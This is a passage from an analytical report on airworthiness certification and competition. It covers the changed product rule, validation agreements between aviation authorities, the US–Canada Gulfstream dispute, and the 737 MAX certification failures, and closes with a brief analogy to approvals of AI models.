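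An applicant that has to pay for its authority's work is also at a disadvantage to one whose authority relies on taxpayers. Siemens reports that FAA experts spent more than 200,000 hours on the 787. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 200,000 hours would cost $40 million, or about 0.3% of the lower estimate of the aircraft's development cost. A difference in fees might matter to a small firm, but for a large airliner it is minor compared with a year's delay.

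### Why a modified aircraft can meet older rules

The clearest departure from equal treatment is in the rules themselves. Authorities keep amending airworthiness requirements, and a new design has to meet the current ones. The changed product rule (14 CFR 21.101) may allow a modified design, or derivative, to meet some older ones instead.

An earlier version of the rule, reproduced in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let the applicant choose between the regulations in its original certificate and those in force when it applied for the change. A manufacturer could therefore keep modifying the same aircraft for decades without bringing it up to date. The FAA tightened the rule in 2000 because of a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to earlier ones, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed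 Products* (2000).

The current text, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, starts from the opposite position. The change, and every area it affects, must meet the latest requirements unless an exception applies. A large airliner can use an older version of a requirement in any of these cases:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant. A change is always significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.
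- The change does not affect the part in question.
- The change does affect the part, but meeting the latest requirement would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

The older version of a requirement generally cannot predate the one in the aircraft's existing certificate. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would need to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

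A manufacturer that wants to fit more powerful brakes to an airliner certified in 1995 may be able to meet the 1995 requirements if the FAA finds the change not significant. If the brakes are part of a significant redesign, they normally have to meet today's requirements, while the unchanged cabin doors can stay as they were. A competitor's completely new airliner has to meet today's requirements throughout. The two aircraft could then compete for the same order, having met different versions of the rules. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a derivative by amending the previous generation's certificate.

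There are good reasons for the exceptions. An old design has a service record that a new one lacks, and a manufacturer that had to recertify a whole aircraft to fit better brakes might decide not to fit them. The research organisation Mitre found "no clear safety benefit" in setting a time limit on amended certificates, according to Aviation Week's *FAA’s Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. Mitre saw more promise in identifying the newer rules that matter most for safety and applying those to derivatives.

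Applying the exceptions evenly is harder. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) came from an FAA committee made up largely of manufacturers and other firms that modify aircraft. It found that gaps in the guidance had led to inconsistent application of the rules, and sometimes to a failure to consider whether an aircraft needed a new certificate.

A group of aviation authorities from several countries warned in 2022 that fixed thresholds for requiring a new certificate "may be a source of unfairness between applicants". Suppose the FAA required one whenever an aircraft's weight rose by more than a set percentage. One manufacturer may have designed its wings from the start to carry a heavier version, while another has to redesign them. The second aircraft would need far more investigation for the same weight increase. The group therefore preferred to consider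 several kinds of change together, which is fairer in principle but leaves more to judgement.

Whether a design change is found to be significant can decide whether a manufacturer with an old certificate has to meet current requirements or older, cheaper ones. In a July 2026 addendum, the FAA Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee made 28 further recommendations, many of them new definitions. The authorities had objected to one of the committee's earlier definitions because it was imprecise and might lead to fewer findings that a change was significant. The committee replaced it with a simpler one.

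### Fixed costs and new entrants

As with the Common Criteria for computer products, a fixed certification cost is a greater burden for a manufacturer with fewer sales. Suppose, using invented figures, that certifying an airliner costs $1 billion and each aircraft sells for $50 million.

| Aircraft sold | Certification cost per aircraft | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $250,000 | 0.5% |
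| 1,000 | $1 million | 2% |
| 200 | $5 million | 10% |

A manufacturer that sells 200 aircraft would have to save $4.75 million per aircraft elsewhere to match the costs of a competitor that sells 4,000. It also has to commit most of the money before it knows how many it will sell.

Derivatives widen this gap. If the established manufacturer can modify an older aircraft and certify the result for $300 million, it needs only 1,200 sales to bring the certification cost down to $250,000 per aircraft. The newcomer has no certified design to modify. The changed product rule is open to every holder of a type certificate, but the newcomer must first pay the full $1 billion to get one.

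The makers of electric air taxis show what this burden is like for new companies. Their aircraft take off vertically, fly on electric power and rely on advanced automation, a combination the existing rules did not anticipate. The FAA therefore requires them to meet special conditions before it issues a type certificate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft*. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that in March 2026 the FAA was still evaluating electric aircraft and engine designs case by case. Holland & Knight report that a speaker at a December 2025 hearing said no maker of these aircraft yet had a type certificate.

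Part of this burden reflects a real difference in risk, because nobody has decades of experience with electric air taxis. A requirement can be competitively neutral and still cost more for a novel aircraft if the extra work is needed to answer a safety question already settled for older designs. The burden is no longer neutral when the newcomer bears other costs, such as the cost of waiting while an authority writes rules that will benefit later applicants. These companies probably face both kinds of cost, and we can't tell from the length of the delay how much of it is due to each.

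### Other explanations for aviation's safety record

Airlines have become very safe under this system, but that does not prove uniform certification is the reason. Several other features of the industry discourage firms from cutting assurance.

Crashes are hard to hide, and public investigators look for their causes. The American accident investigation agency, the NTSB, drew on investigations of four airliner accidents for its *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006). Each had raised questions about how the FAA certified aircraft. The investigators who exposed certification's faults may therefore deserve some of the credit it receives.

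Airlines are also expert buyers. They have engineers and pilots who can question the manufacturer, and a crash damages their reputation and costs their insurers money. The second step of the erosion argument, that buyers cannot easily see how much assurance a firm has done, is therefore weaker for aircraft than for many other products. Liability also puts pressure on manufacturers, since they may have to compensate victims' families long after the sale.

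Slow product cycles reduce the temptation to hurry. Cutting a month of testing from an eight-year programme shortens it by about 1%, and the aircraft type may then stay in production for decades. Its long service life also lets engineers learn from small failures. When one airline reports a cracked part, the manufacturer and the authority can have the same part inspected on every aircraft of that type, including those of the airline's competitors.

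Airlines around the world fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, but accident rates differ considerably between regions. Design certification cannot explain those differences, so training, maintenance and the supervision of airlines must matter a great deal.

Derivatives offer a more direct test of the rules. An older design and a newer one may share the same airlines, insurers and liability law but meet different versions of a requirement. If the newer requirement works, the hazard it addresses should be rarer on the newer aircraft, while unrelated hazards should differ less. Researchers would probably have to count incidents instead of crashes, because fatal accidents are too rare to compare reliably. They would also have to allow for the age of the aircraft.

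An authority could check whether its rules make manufacturers test more than they otherwise would by comparing the test plans it approved with the tests each firm ran on its own initiative. Firms that routinely test much more than the authority requires are probably motivated largely by reputation and liability, while firms that run only the required tests would probably do less without the requirement.

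Even that would show only that strict rules matter, not that they have to be the same for everyone. To test uniformity, researchers would need a period when two competing manufacturers faced different requirements for the same hazard. They could then check whether the firm under the weaker rule tested less and won sales as a result, and whether its rival responded by cutting its voluntary tests or asking its authority for relief.

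## How do agreements between aviation authorities extend the requirements across borders?

A manufacturer that wants to sell an airliner abroad needs approval from the importing country's authority as well as its own. Agreements between authorities make the second approval much cheaper. The importing authority relies on most of the home authority's checks and rechecks only selected parts of the design. This review, called validation, keeps the importing country's requirements in force without making the manufacturer repeat the whole process.

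### What the Chicago Convention guarantees

The main treaty on civil aviation is the Chicago Convention, which governments signed on 7 December 1944. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the official text as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000). Under Article 33, each member state must recognise an airworthiness certificate issued by the state where the aircraft is registered, provided that the requirements for that certificate were "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. An airliner registered in Brazil can therefore land in Paris without a French inspector certifying it again.

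Annex 8 to the Convention sets the minimum standards for airworthiness. These standards are broad, and countries with large aircraft industries write their own much more detailed rules, such as Part 25 and CS-25. ICAO audits states but does not certify aircraft. It checks whether each state has the laws, trained staff and procedures to oversee aviation safety, and it publishes the results. An audit might show that a country has too few inspectors, but it does not assess whether individual aircraft are safe.

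Article 33 helps an aircraft that stays on its home country's register and visits other countries, but it does much less for a manufacturer trying to sell abroad. If a French airline buys the aircraft and registers it in France, the aircraft needs a French airworthiness certificate, and EASA must first have approved the design. An aircraft that fell short of an international standard when it was certified has even less protection, because Article 40 leaves its registration and use to the discretion of the importing state. Meeting the minimum standards is therefore not enough to enter the largest markets. For example, a Chinese type certificate alone did not allow China's C919 airliner to enter the European or US market.

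### The agreement between the United States and the EU

An aviation safety agreement between the United States and the EU has been in force since 1 May 2011, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*. FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out the working rules. The FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists the current version of these procedures as Revision 7, which took effect in November 2023, along with a June 2025 amendment that mostly changed the paperwork for exported parts. The agreement does not cover Norway, Iceland, Switzerland or Liechtenstein, which belong to EASA but not to the EU.

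Under the agreement, American and European rules remain separate. Some American requirements are stricter than their European counterparts and some are more lenient, and an exported design has to meet the importer's requirements. But the authorities share the work of checking. EASA can find that a European airliner meets American requirements, and the FAA considers that finding as valid as its own. The amount of checking the importing authority does itself depends on which of three routes applies.

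| Route | Typical use | What the importing authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, repairs, many replacement parts | Nothing: the home authority's approval is enough |
| Streamlined validation | Changes that require a new or revised certificate but raise no new issues; most new piston engines and propellers | Issues its own approval without a technical review, within 15 working days for a change or 20 for a new type |
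| Technical validation | New aircraft types; changes that involve new technology, special conditions or exemptions | May review selected parts of the design before issuing its own approval |

The home authority decides which route applies. If the importing authority disagrees, it can mark the case for a later audit, but it must follow the home authority's decision in the meantime. The home authority's decision also holds under the changed product rule. If the FAA finds that a change to a Boeing airliner is not significant, EASA accepts the finding. If such a finding lets a manufacturer use older requirements at home, the manufacturer may therefore keep that advantage when it exports.

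The authorities have gone further for simple aircraft. In *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (2024), EASA's certification director, Rachel Daeschler, set out a lighter process on the agency's behalf for gliders, balloons and small aeroplanes and helicopters of conventional design. Unless the design raises a new issue, the importing authority reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, and the noise and emissions data. Both authorities have limited staff and want to spend more time on riskier projects.

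### A new airliner goes through validation

Suppose a European manufacturer wants to sell American airlines a new airliner whose wheel brakes use electric motors instead of hydraulic pressure. Suppose also that the FAA has never assessed such brakes. Validation would go roughly as follows.

1. EASA sends the FAA an application that describes the design, the special conditions and exemptions that apply to it, and how the manufacturer is showing compliance. The FAA has 10 working days to acknowledge it and 30 to ask for anything missing.
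2. FAA engineers meet the manufacturer, normally with EASA present, to learn how the aircraft works. The FAA then sets the American certification basis. It generally uses the rules in force when the manufacturer applied to EASA, so the manufacturer does not face newer rules just because it applied to the FAA later.
3. The FAA writes a work plan that lists what it will examine for itself. The brakes qualify because the technology is new. If nothing about the wings or cabin doors is unusual, EASA checks them against the American requirements on the FAA's behalf.
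4. The FAA examines the items on its list. If its engineers want to read a brake test report, they have to justify the request to their managers. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft to become familiar with it, but not to repeat EASA's tests.
5. EASA confirms in writing that the aircraft meets the American requirements, and the FAA issues its own type certificate.

An authority may put something on the work plan because it involves new technology, a familiar technology in an unfamiliar role, a new means of compliance, or a new exemption or special condition. Each authority also publishes a list of "Safety Emphasis Items", which are subjects it wants to examine on every product of a certain class. A subject may be on the list because the two authorities interpret a rule differently or because of a known safety problem. If the FAA added the cabin doors to its plan without such a reason, EASA would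 be expected to challenge the addition.

A technology counts as new only if the authority as a whole has no experience with it. Once the FAA has approved one manufacturer's electric brakes, a rival with similar brakes should face less scrutiny. The first manufacturer therefore bears the cost of the extra scrutiny, as the first makers of air taxis do.

The manufacturer can reduce its own costs by applying to both authorities at the same time and designing the aircraft for both sets of rules. If it waits until EASA has finished, it may have to alter a completed design or run more tests to satisfy the FAA.

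### Settling disputes and maintaining confidence

When the two project managers disagree, they refer the question to their own managers, who can pass it up as far as a board of senior staff from both authorities. If the dispute is over what a rule means, the authority that issued the rule makes the final decision. EASA therefore cannot help a European manufacturer by interpreting an American requirement more leniently than the FAA does.

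Each authority also has to tell the other about significant changes to its laws, its organisation or the work it delegates to manufacturers. Each checks a sample of the other's approvals after they are issued, usually by reviewing documents. These checks can lead the authorities to retrain staff or revise the list of subjects that need extra attention. But FAA and EASA agreed to use the results to question an existing certificate only if they reveal an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental requirements, so a manufacturer will usually keep the benefit of a lenient decision.

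The authorities also keep figures on validation, including the number of projects, the staff hours spent on them and how long approval takes, partly to reduce the importing authority's involvement. The figures can show that validation is becoming quicker, but not whether it is missing more hazards.

### Agreements with other countries

The EU and Canada have similar procedures, and EASA (2018) published the fourth revision in December 2018. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA, 2026) signed revised procedures with Brazil in April 2026 for projects starting from 1 July. Japan has agreements with both the United States and the EU. The American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities also meet to look for common answers to questions that affect all four.

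The United States signs airworthiness agreements of this kind only with countries that already manufacture aircraft, according to the FAA, as quoted in *FAA, EASA Publish TIP 7 & Update AIR Contacts* by ARSA, a trade association for repair companies. This is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but it disadvantages the first manufacturer in a country with no aircraft industry, because it cannot use any of these shortcuts.

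### What validation does to competition

Validation helps manufacturers with few sales the most. In the earlier example with invented figures, certifying an airliner cost $1 billion. The total would be $2 billion if a foreign authority repeated all the work, and $1.1 billion if it repeated a tenth. The $900 million saved is $225,000 per aircraft for a manufacturer that sells 4,000, and $4.5 million per aircraft for one that sells 200.

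Validation also removes most of the benefit of choosing a home authority with weak rules. A manufacturer could certify its airliner cheaply in such a country, but it would still have to meet the FAA's requirements to sell to American airlines and EASA's to sell to European ones. A manufacturer that doesn't need those markets, because it can sell enough aircraft at home or in other countries with weak rules, may decide not to apply for validation.

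A home authority that has strict rules but checks compliance carelessly is a more serious problem. The FAA relies on EASA for everything outside the work plan, so if EASA missed a fault in the cabin doors, the FAA would probably miss it too. As in the earlier example of two firms under different authorities, a manufacturer whose faults are less likely to be detected has a reason to cut assurance, even under the same rules. The agreements deal with unequal rules much better than with unequal checking, and the sample audits are the main protection against the latter.

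### Do air taxi makers look for lenient authorities?

Electric air taxis are a good test of this reasoning, because a company with no other product has a strong reason to start flying wherever it can. In *Viewpoint*, an opinion article in Aviation Week, Dómhnal Slattery accuses some makers of "certification tourism", by which he means seeking early approval from authorities that lack international recognition for certifying aircraft. He argues that such approvals may cover only a small part of the conditions in which the aircraft would fly, and that they do not assess its long-term durability or the integrity of its software.

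Slattery chairs Vertical Aerospace, which makes air taxis and is seeking certification from the British and European authorities. His company would gain if investors and customers gave less weight to its rivals' early approvals, and he recommends the route it has already chosen. He also has a legitimate reason for concern, since a crash involving a rival's aircraft could set back the whole industry.

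He names no company and no specific approval, so his article is weak evidence that anyone is avoiding proper assurance. He also overstates ICAO's role when he suggests that its framework determines which authorities can issue certificates for others to validate. Annex 8 makes the state with jurisdiction over the design organisation responsible for certifying the design, and ICAO does not keep a list of authorities that are good enough. The FAA and EASA have a special position because of their experience, the size of their markets and their agreements with other authorities.

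Even if Slattery is right about his rivals, their early approvals would not get them into the American or European market. He also expects them to have trouble with insurers and lenders, who look for internationally recognised certification. Air taxis cannot use the lighter process for simple aircraft, because it excludes electric propulsion, so they must go through normal validation.

But an early start could still help a company. If it carries passengers in one city while a more cautious rival waits, it earns fares, attracts investors and gains flying experience, so it might have more money left when it reaches the FAA's final tests. Some of that experience could also be useful evidence of safety, which would make starting small a sensible way to develop a new kind of aircraft. Slattery claims that aircraft certified only to narrow local standards almost always need major redesigns later,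 but he gives no examples. Comparing the tests that local authorities required with those that the FAA or EASA later required for the same aircraft would show how much the early approvals left out.

Faster approval by the main authorities would reduce applicants' temptation to seek approval elsewhere. In June 2026, these authorities promised to streamline approvals for advanced aviation technologies and bring their certification processes closer together (EASA, 2026).

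### Validation as a trade weapon

An authority that can refuse a foreign design for safety reasons can also refuse it to protect a domestic manufacturer, and outsiders may be unable to tell which reason is the real one. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the United States and Canada over business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company, and Bombardier, its Canadian rival.

The FAA certified Gulfstream's G500 in 2018, its G600 in 2019, its G700 in 2024 and its G800 in 2025. At the start of 2026, Canada had approved none of them. In paNOW's *Fact File* (2026), an article by The Canadian Press, John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said Transport Canada was worried that the fuel systems could freeze. The FAA had exempted Gulfstream from its rule on fuel icing, which allowed the company to certify the jets first and deal with the problem later. For the G700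 and G800, Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove that the aircraft worked properly where ice might form in the fuel system, according to WTOP's *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026).

On 29 January, President Trump announced that the United States was revoking the type certificates of Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified the Gulfstreams. AIN (2026) reported that he also threatened a 50% tariff. The industry news service ch-aviation noted that he had no direct legal mandate to decertify aircraft. Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said he did not interfere in certification, but his department also spoke of "maintaining market access on both sides of the border", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026).

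Canada approved all four Gulfstream models within four weeks of the threat. CJME reported that Canada approved the two older models on 15 February and the G700 and G800 on 23 February. Bombardier's aircraft kept their American approval.

Trump later claimed that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstreams for ten years because it wanted the whole market for Bombardier. The oldest of the four models had held its American certificate for less than eight years, and Canada had a real safety question to settle. Gradek also blamed staff losses at Transport Canada and the closer scrutiny of American designs that followed the 737 MAX crashes. But the timing of the approval is hard to explain on technical grounds alone, because Canada approved the G700 and G800 about ten months before Gulfstream's deadline for proving their fuel systems safe in icing conditions. MacKinnon denied that political pressure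 had influenced the decision. To judge his denial, outsiders would need to know what evidence Gulfstream supplied in January and February and whether Canada attached conditions to its approval.

Whatever the reason for the delay, it kept four competing jets out of Bombardier's home market. The exemption had also given Gulfstream an advantage by letting it sell aircraft in the United States before completing part of its assurance. Validation exists partly to catch decisions like that one. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, a new exemption can justify a technical review.

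Trump threatened Bombardier again in September, after trade talks collapsed and long after Canada approved the Gulfstreams. CBS News' *Bombardier caught in the crossfire of escalating U.S.-Canada trade feud* reported that this time he said he would block the company's sales unless it built its aircraft in the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026) reported that he dropped the threat in October, citing jobs in Kansas, where Bombardier employs 1,500 people in Wichita.

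Threats like these could weaken assurance even if no government carries them out. An authority that finds a fault in a foreign design may hesitate to insist on a correction if its own country's manufacturers could lose a major market as a result. Countries with large markets can make the most credible threats, so their manufacturers may get easier reviews abroad than competitors from smaller countries.

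## Why did common requirements not prevent the 737 MAX failures?

Boeing and Airbus had to meet broadly the same airworthiness requirements, but competition still influenced how much assurance the 737 MAX received. Boeing wanted an aircraft it could sell quickly and that airlines' pilots could fly with little retraining, which gave its staff a reason to make new features look minor. The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. One of the new features, a flight control function called MCAS, played a critical part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

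### Catching up with the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but around June 2011 it began developing the MAX instead, as a "competitive answer" to its rival. That phrase comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021, in which Boeing admitted the facts behind a fraud charge and prosecutors agreed to put off the case.

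A derivative was quicker to develop than a new aircraft, and the changed product rule let Boeing keep some older requirements. The original 737 dates from 1967. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied. The A320neo was also a derivative, but of a much newer design, the 1980s A320.

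One of the older requirements concerned warnings to pilots. Since 1982, new types of airliner have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that the 737 was the only Boeing airliner family without such a system and that having one might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

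Boeing also wanted to spare its customers the cost of simulator training. The FAA compares a new version of an aircraft with the previous one and sets the training pilots need on a scale from Level A to Level E. A pilot can complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet. Level D generally means travelling to a full-flight simulator, a machine that costs millions of dollars, and the pilot cannot fly passengers in the meantime. Airlines that already flew the 737 would save money by choosing the MAX over the Airbus if the MAX needed no more than Level B training.

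Boeing stated this as a design objective. It also reportedly promised Southwest Airlines a price rebate if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. Boeing estimated that this training for the MAX would cost it $243.6 million. One of its technical pilots wrote in 2014 that losing Level B would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders".

This objective affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates a speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The House committee also found that Boeing had cut 2,000 hours from its retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money, and that managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Some of the hours cut may have been redundant, but the airspeed indicator is a clear case of managers rejecting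 a safety feature to meet a commercial target.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX's larger engines, and their position under the wings, made its nose pitch up during a sharp turn at high speed. Passenger flights do not normally include such a turn, but an aircraft has to handle it acceptably to be certified. To meet this common requirement, Boeing created the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

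Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds to meet another requirement, on how the aircraft behaves near a stall. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. MCAS had originally worked only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound), but it could now work from about Mach 0.2, a range that includes takeoff and landing speeds. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, although the MAX carried two.

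Some Boeing employees had already seen the danger. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 another employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation.

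### What the FAA knew

Two separate groups at the FAA evaluated the MAX. One decided whether it met the airworthiness standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots would need. In June 2015 Boeing told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS operated only in sharp, high-speed turns. When Boeing later expanded MCAS, it told some of the airworthiness staff but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016.

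That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague. Neither man corrected the mistake. The chief technical pilot asked the evaluators to delete MCAS from their report, saying it worked only outside normal flight. They agreed, and the report they published in July 2017 required no more than Level B training. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS either. FAA officials had approved removing it from Boeing's operations manual within hours of the March 2016 redesign, which they had not heard about.

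The accounts differ on how much the airworthiness staff understood. The prosecutors' document records that Boeing disclosed the expansion to them, while the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to make an independent assessment. Both can be true, because the review also found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety analyses and other certification documents as MCAS changed. An official could therefore have heard about the new speed range without understanding what it meant for the whole aircraft.

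The prosecutors and the House committee also differ on how far the blame extends. In 2021 prosecutors attributed the deception to two technical pilots and concluded that senior management had not facilitated it. The House committee describes a wider problem. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". The committee was asking a broader question than the prosecutors, who were describing a specific crime. But the plan to play down MCAS predates that crime by three years, which makes it hard to blame the two pilots for everything that went wrong.

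### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew regained control by cutting electrical power to the tail's control system. They did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

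The FAA issued emergency instructions to pilots but allowed the MAX to keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

Poor maintenance may have contributed to the first crash. Investigators found that photographs supposedly showing the Lion Air sensor repair were of a different aircraft. But sensors sometimes fail at well-run airlines too, and a design that relies on a single sensor has no protection when that happens.

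### How delegation let the scope shrink

The FAA delegated much of the MAX's certification to a unit of Boeing employees, who examined evidence and decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design complied. An FAA office supervised the unit and made some of the decisions itself. Most aviation authorities delegate similarly because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new design best.

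The weakness is in how the FAA decides which reviews to keep. Its specialists should closely examine any system that is new or critical to safety, but they can reasonably let the company review what looks like a small addition to a familiar system. The decision depends on the manufacturer's description of the system, and the manufacturer saves time and money if that description is reassuring. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety, and the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of it as a complete function.

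Suppose a manufacturer adds software that can release an airliner's brakes automatically. If the manufacturer describes it as an improvement to the existing anti-skid system, its own staff may decide whether it meets the requirements, but if the manufacturer describes it as a new automatic function, the authority may want to see every failure analysis. The same written requirements apply in both cases, but there is much less independent checking in the first.

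Delegated Boeing employees could have corrected this by telling the FAA what they knew. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four who knew about the 10-second simulator test did so, and one delegated employee had agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Withholding important evidence did not always break the rules, since Boeing was not required to share the simulator result.

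The FAA might have noticed anyway if it had asked more questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a staff shortage may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and that some of those involved had limited experience with its key technologies. The panel concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays adequately involved.

### Repairs and penalties

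Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing redesigned MCAS to be less powerful and to compare readings from both sensors. The FAA's review before the MAX returned to service listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated activation as the first two safety issues. Foreign authorities had relied on much of the FAA's work when they first validated the aircraft, but this time EASA and several others carried out their own reviews. EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA.

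In December 2020 Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act strengthened the FAA's control over delegated staff and required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information. It also required new airliners certified more than two years later to have a modern crew-alerting system. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10, both versions of the aircraft that had crashed, missed that deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

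*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 and that it is the first airliner certified under the Act's full requirements. These include further safety assessments and studies of how pilots interact with the aircraft. The deadlines for the other improvements run from that approval. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have better protection against false sensor readings, and existing MAX aircraft must have it by October 2029. Pilots must also be able to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

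Before certifying the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed significant parts of the work on the aircraft's flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerting. This is the most relevant change to delegation because the original certification failed in these areas.

A better-known change concerns who issues airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegated authority for three years, and it later restored the power to issue these certificates, first in a limited form and then more fully in July 2026. The FAA argued that restoring this power would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. Closer inspection could improve production, but it does little to stop a company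 from describing a new system as an old one.

Production problems had already revived the criminal case. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA limited Boeing's monthly production of the MAX, then raised the limit in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), prosecutors agreed to ask the court to dismiss the charge, and Boeing agreed to pay a second fine, pay $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

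The first fine was $243.6 million, exactly what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a firm only if it is certain to be caught. The second fine doubled the total to $487.2 million, the legal maximum, which would still be too little to deter a firm if the chance of being caught were below one half. But the 2021 settlement totaled $2.5 billion, about ten times the expected saving, and most of it was compensation for airlines. A loss that large should have made honesty the better choice even if the chance of detection was only slightly above 10%. The technical pilots probably did not weigh the risk this way, because they were thinking about a training decision, not a crash.

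### Did uniform rules fail?

One reading of this history is that uniform rules failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule, and after the crashes both the FAA and Boeing suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed.

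The other reading is that the rules failed where they were not uniform or where nobody independent checked compliance. The exception for crew alerting supports this view, since a completely new airliner would have needed the modern system. The training decision also supports it, because the FAA had a rule that would probably have led it to look harder at MCAS but applied it using false information. Stricter written requirements would not have helped evaluators who had been misinformed about the system.

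This second reading explains more of the case, but it leaves out the assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that a pilot would act immediately to counter unexpected forces on the controls. It took that assumption from FAA guidance and also used it for its other aircraft. The crews in the two accidents faced many alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Because the guidance was a common standard, any manufacturer that followed it could have made the same mistake, even with honest staff and careful reviewers.

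The changed product rule had a similar weakness, because it did not require Boeing to assess every interaction across the aircraft. The panel recommended evaluating each change in the context of the whole aircraft and its crew, and setting criteria for when a design is too old to support modern safety features. These criteria would also make competition more even by limiting how long a manufacturer could benefit from an old certificate.

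We cannot determine from this case how much competition contributed to the failures. Airbus faced pressure from Boeing and also relied on delegated staff, yet the A320neo had no comparable failure. That might reflect a newer original design, better engineering or closer supervision, and comparing only two aircraft is not enough to separate these explanations. The evidence does establish that a firm can gain on a rival by reducing assurance even when both must pass certification.

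### Would frequent approvals make firms more honest?

A firm that needs approval often might have more to lose by deceiving its regulator. An airliner manufacturer may wait years between major approvals, but AI developers release new models every few months. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring them to get permission both before training a large model and before deploying it. If a regulator caught a developer lying, it could examine each of that developer's later models more slowly and suspiciously while rivals moved ahead.

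Suppose a firm would gain 25 by hiding a fault, but has a one-in-two chance of being caught and then losing 10 on each later approval through delay. With two approvals to come, its expected loss is 10, so it would still gain overall by hiding the fault, but with ten to come the expected loss is 50 and it would do better to be honest.

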